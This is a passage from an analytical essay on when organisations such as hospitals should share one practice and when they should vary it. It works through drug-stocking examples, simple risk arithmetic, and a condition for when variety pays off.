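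Organizations also need some practices to match so that they can work together. Hospitals can lend each other a drug when some hold more of it than others, but lending is easier and safer if they stock the same product in the same strength. Nurses who move between hospitals also make fewer mistakes if labels and equipment are familiar.

Uniformity can make mistakes easier to find and repair. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect when all outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they result from many algorithms interacting. The same could be true of accidents. If a practice has a fault that affects one hospital in 100 each year, 100 hospitals using it will report about one case a year. If the hospitals are split evenly among 20 practices with similar but separate faults, the five hospitals using each practice will report a case only about once in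 20 years, and there will be 20 faults to find and correct instead of one.

Making the shared practice safer may also be cheaper than varying it. In the two-practice example, reducing A's yearly risk from 5 to 2.9 percent would lower the expected squared loss to 290, the same as the even split. It would also reduce the average number of failures to 2.9, whereas the split raises it to 5.5. For a hospital drug, that might mean advising every hospital to hold 30 days' supply instead of persuading half of them to do something different.

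### When variety is worth its cost

Variety is worth considering only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over time, for instance because hospitals depend on one another for help. The practices also have to fail for different reasons. If harm grows as the square of the number of failures, an even split is better than using only A when

*p*(B) + 2 × *p*(both) < 3 × *p*(A)

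where each *p* is the yearly chance that the practice, or both practices, will fail. If A's risk is 5 percent and the causes are independent, B's can be as high as about 13.6 percent before the split becomes the worse choice. Since people can rarely measure these probabilities, they should trace what each practice depends on, such as a factory, a supplier or an assumption about deliveries. If both depend on the same thing, the second practice offers little protection.

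The second practice should add little everyday burden, and there shouldn't be a less burdensome way to make the first one safer. It also matters whether the organizations using the second practice know why they use it, and whether those that benefit share the burden. If these conditions hold, a small group using the second practice may be enough, since 20 hospitals on B provided most of the benefit in the example.

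Drug stocks could meet these tests, because extra stock costs money but seldom harms patients, and a hospital with a surplus can help one that has run out. Hand washing before surgery would not meet them, because nothing obvious would make it fail at many hospitals at once, and a hospital that skipped it to preserve variety would harm its own patients without protecting patients elsewhere.
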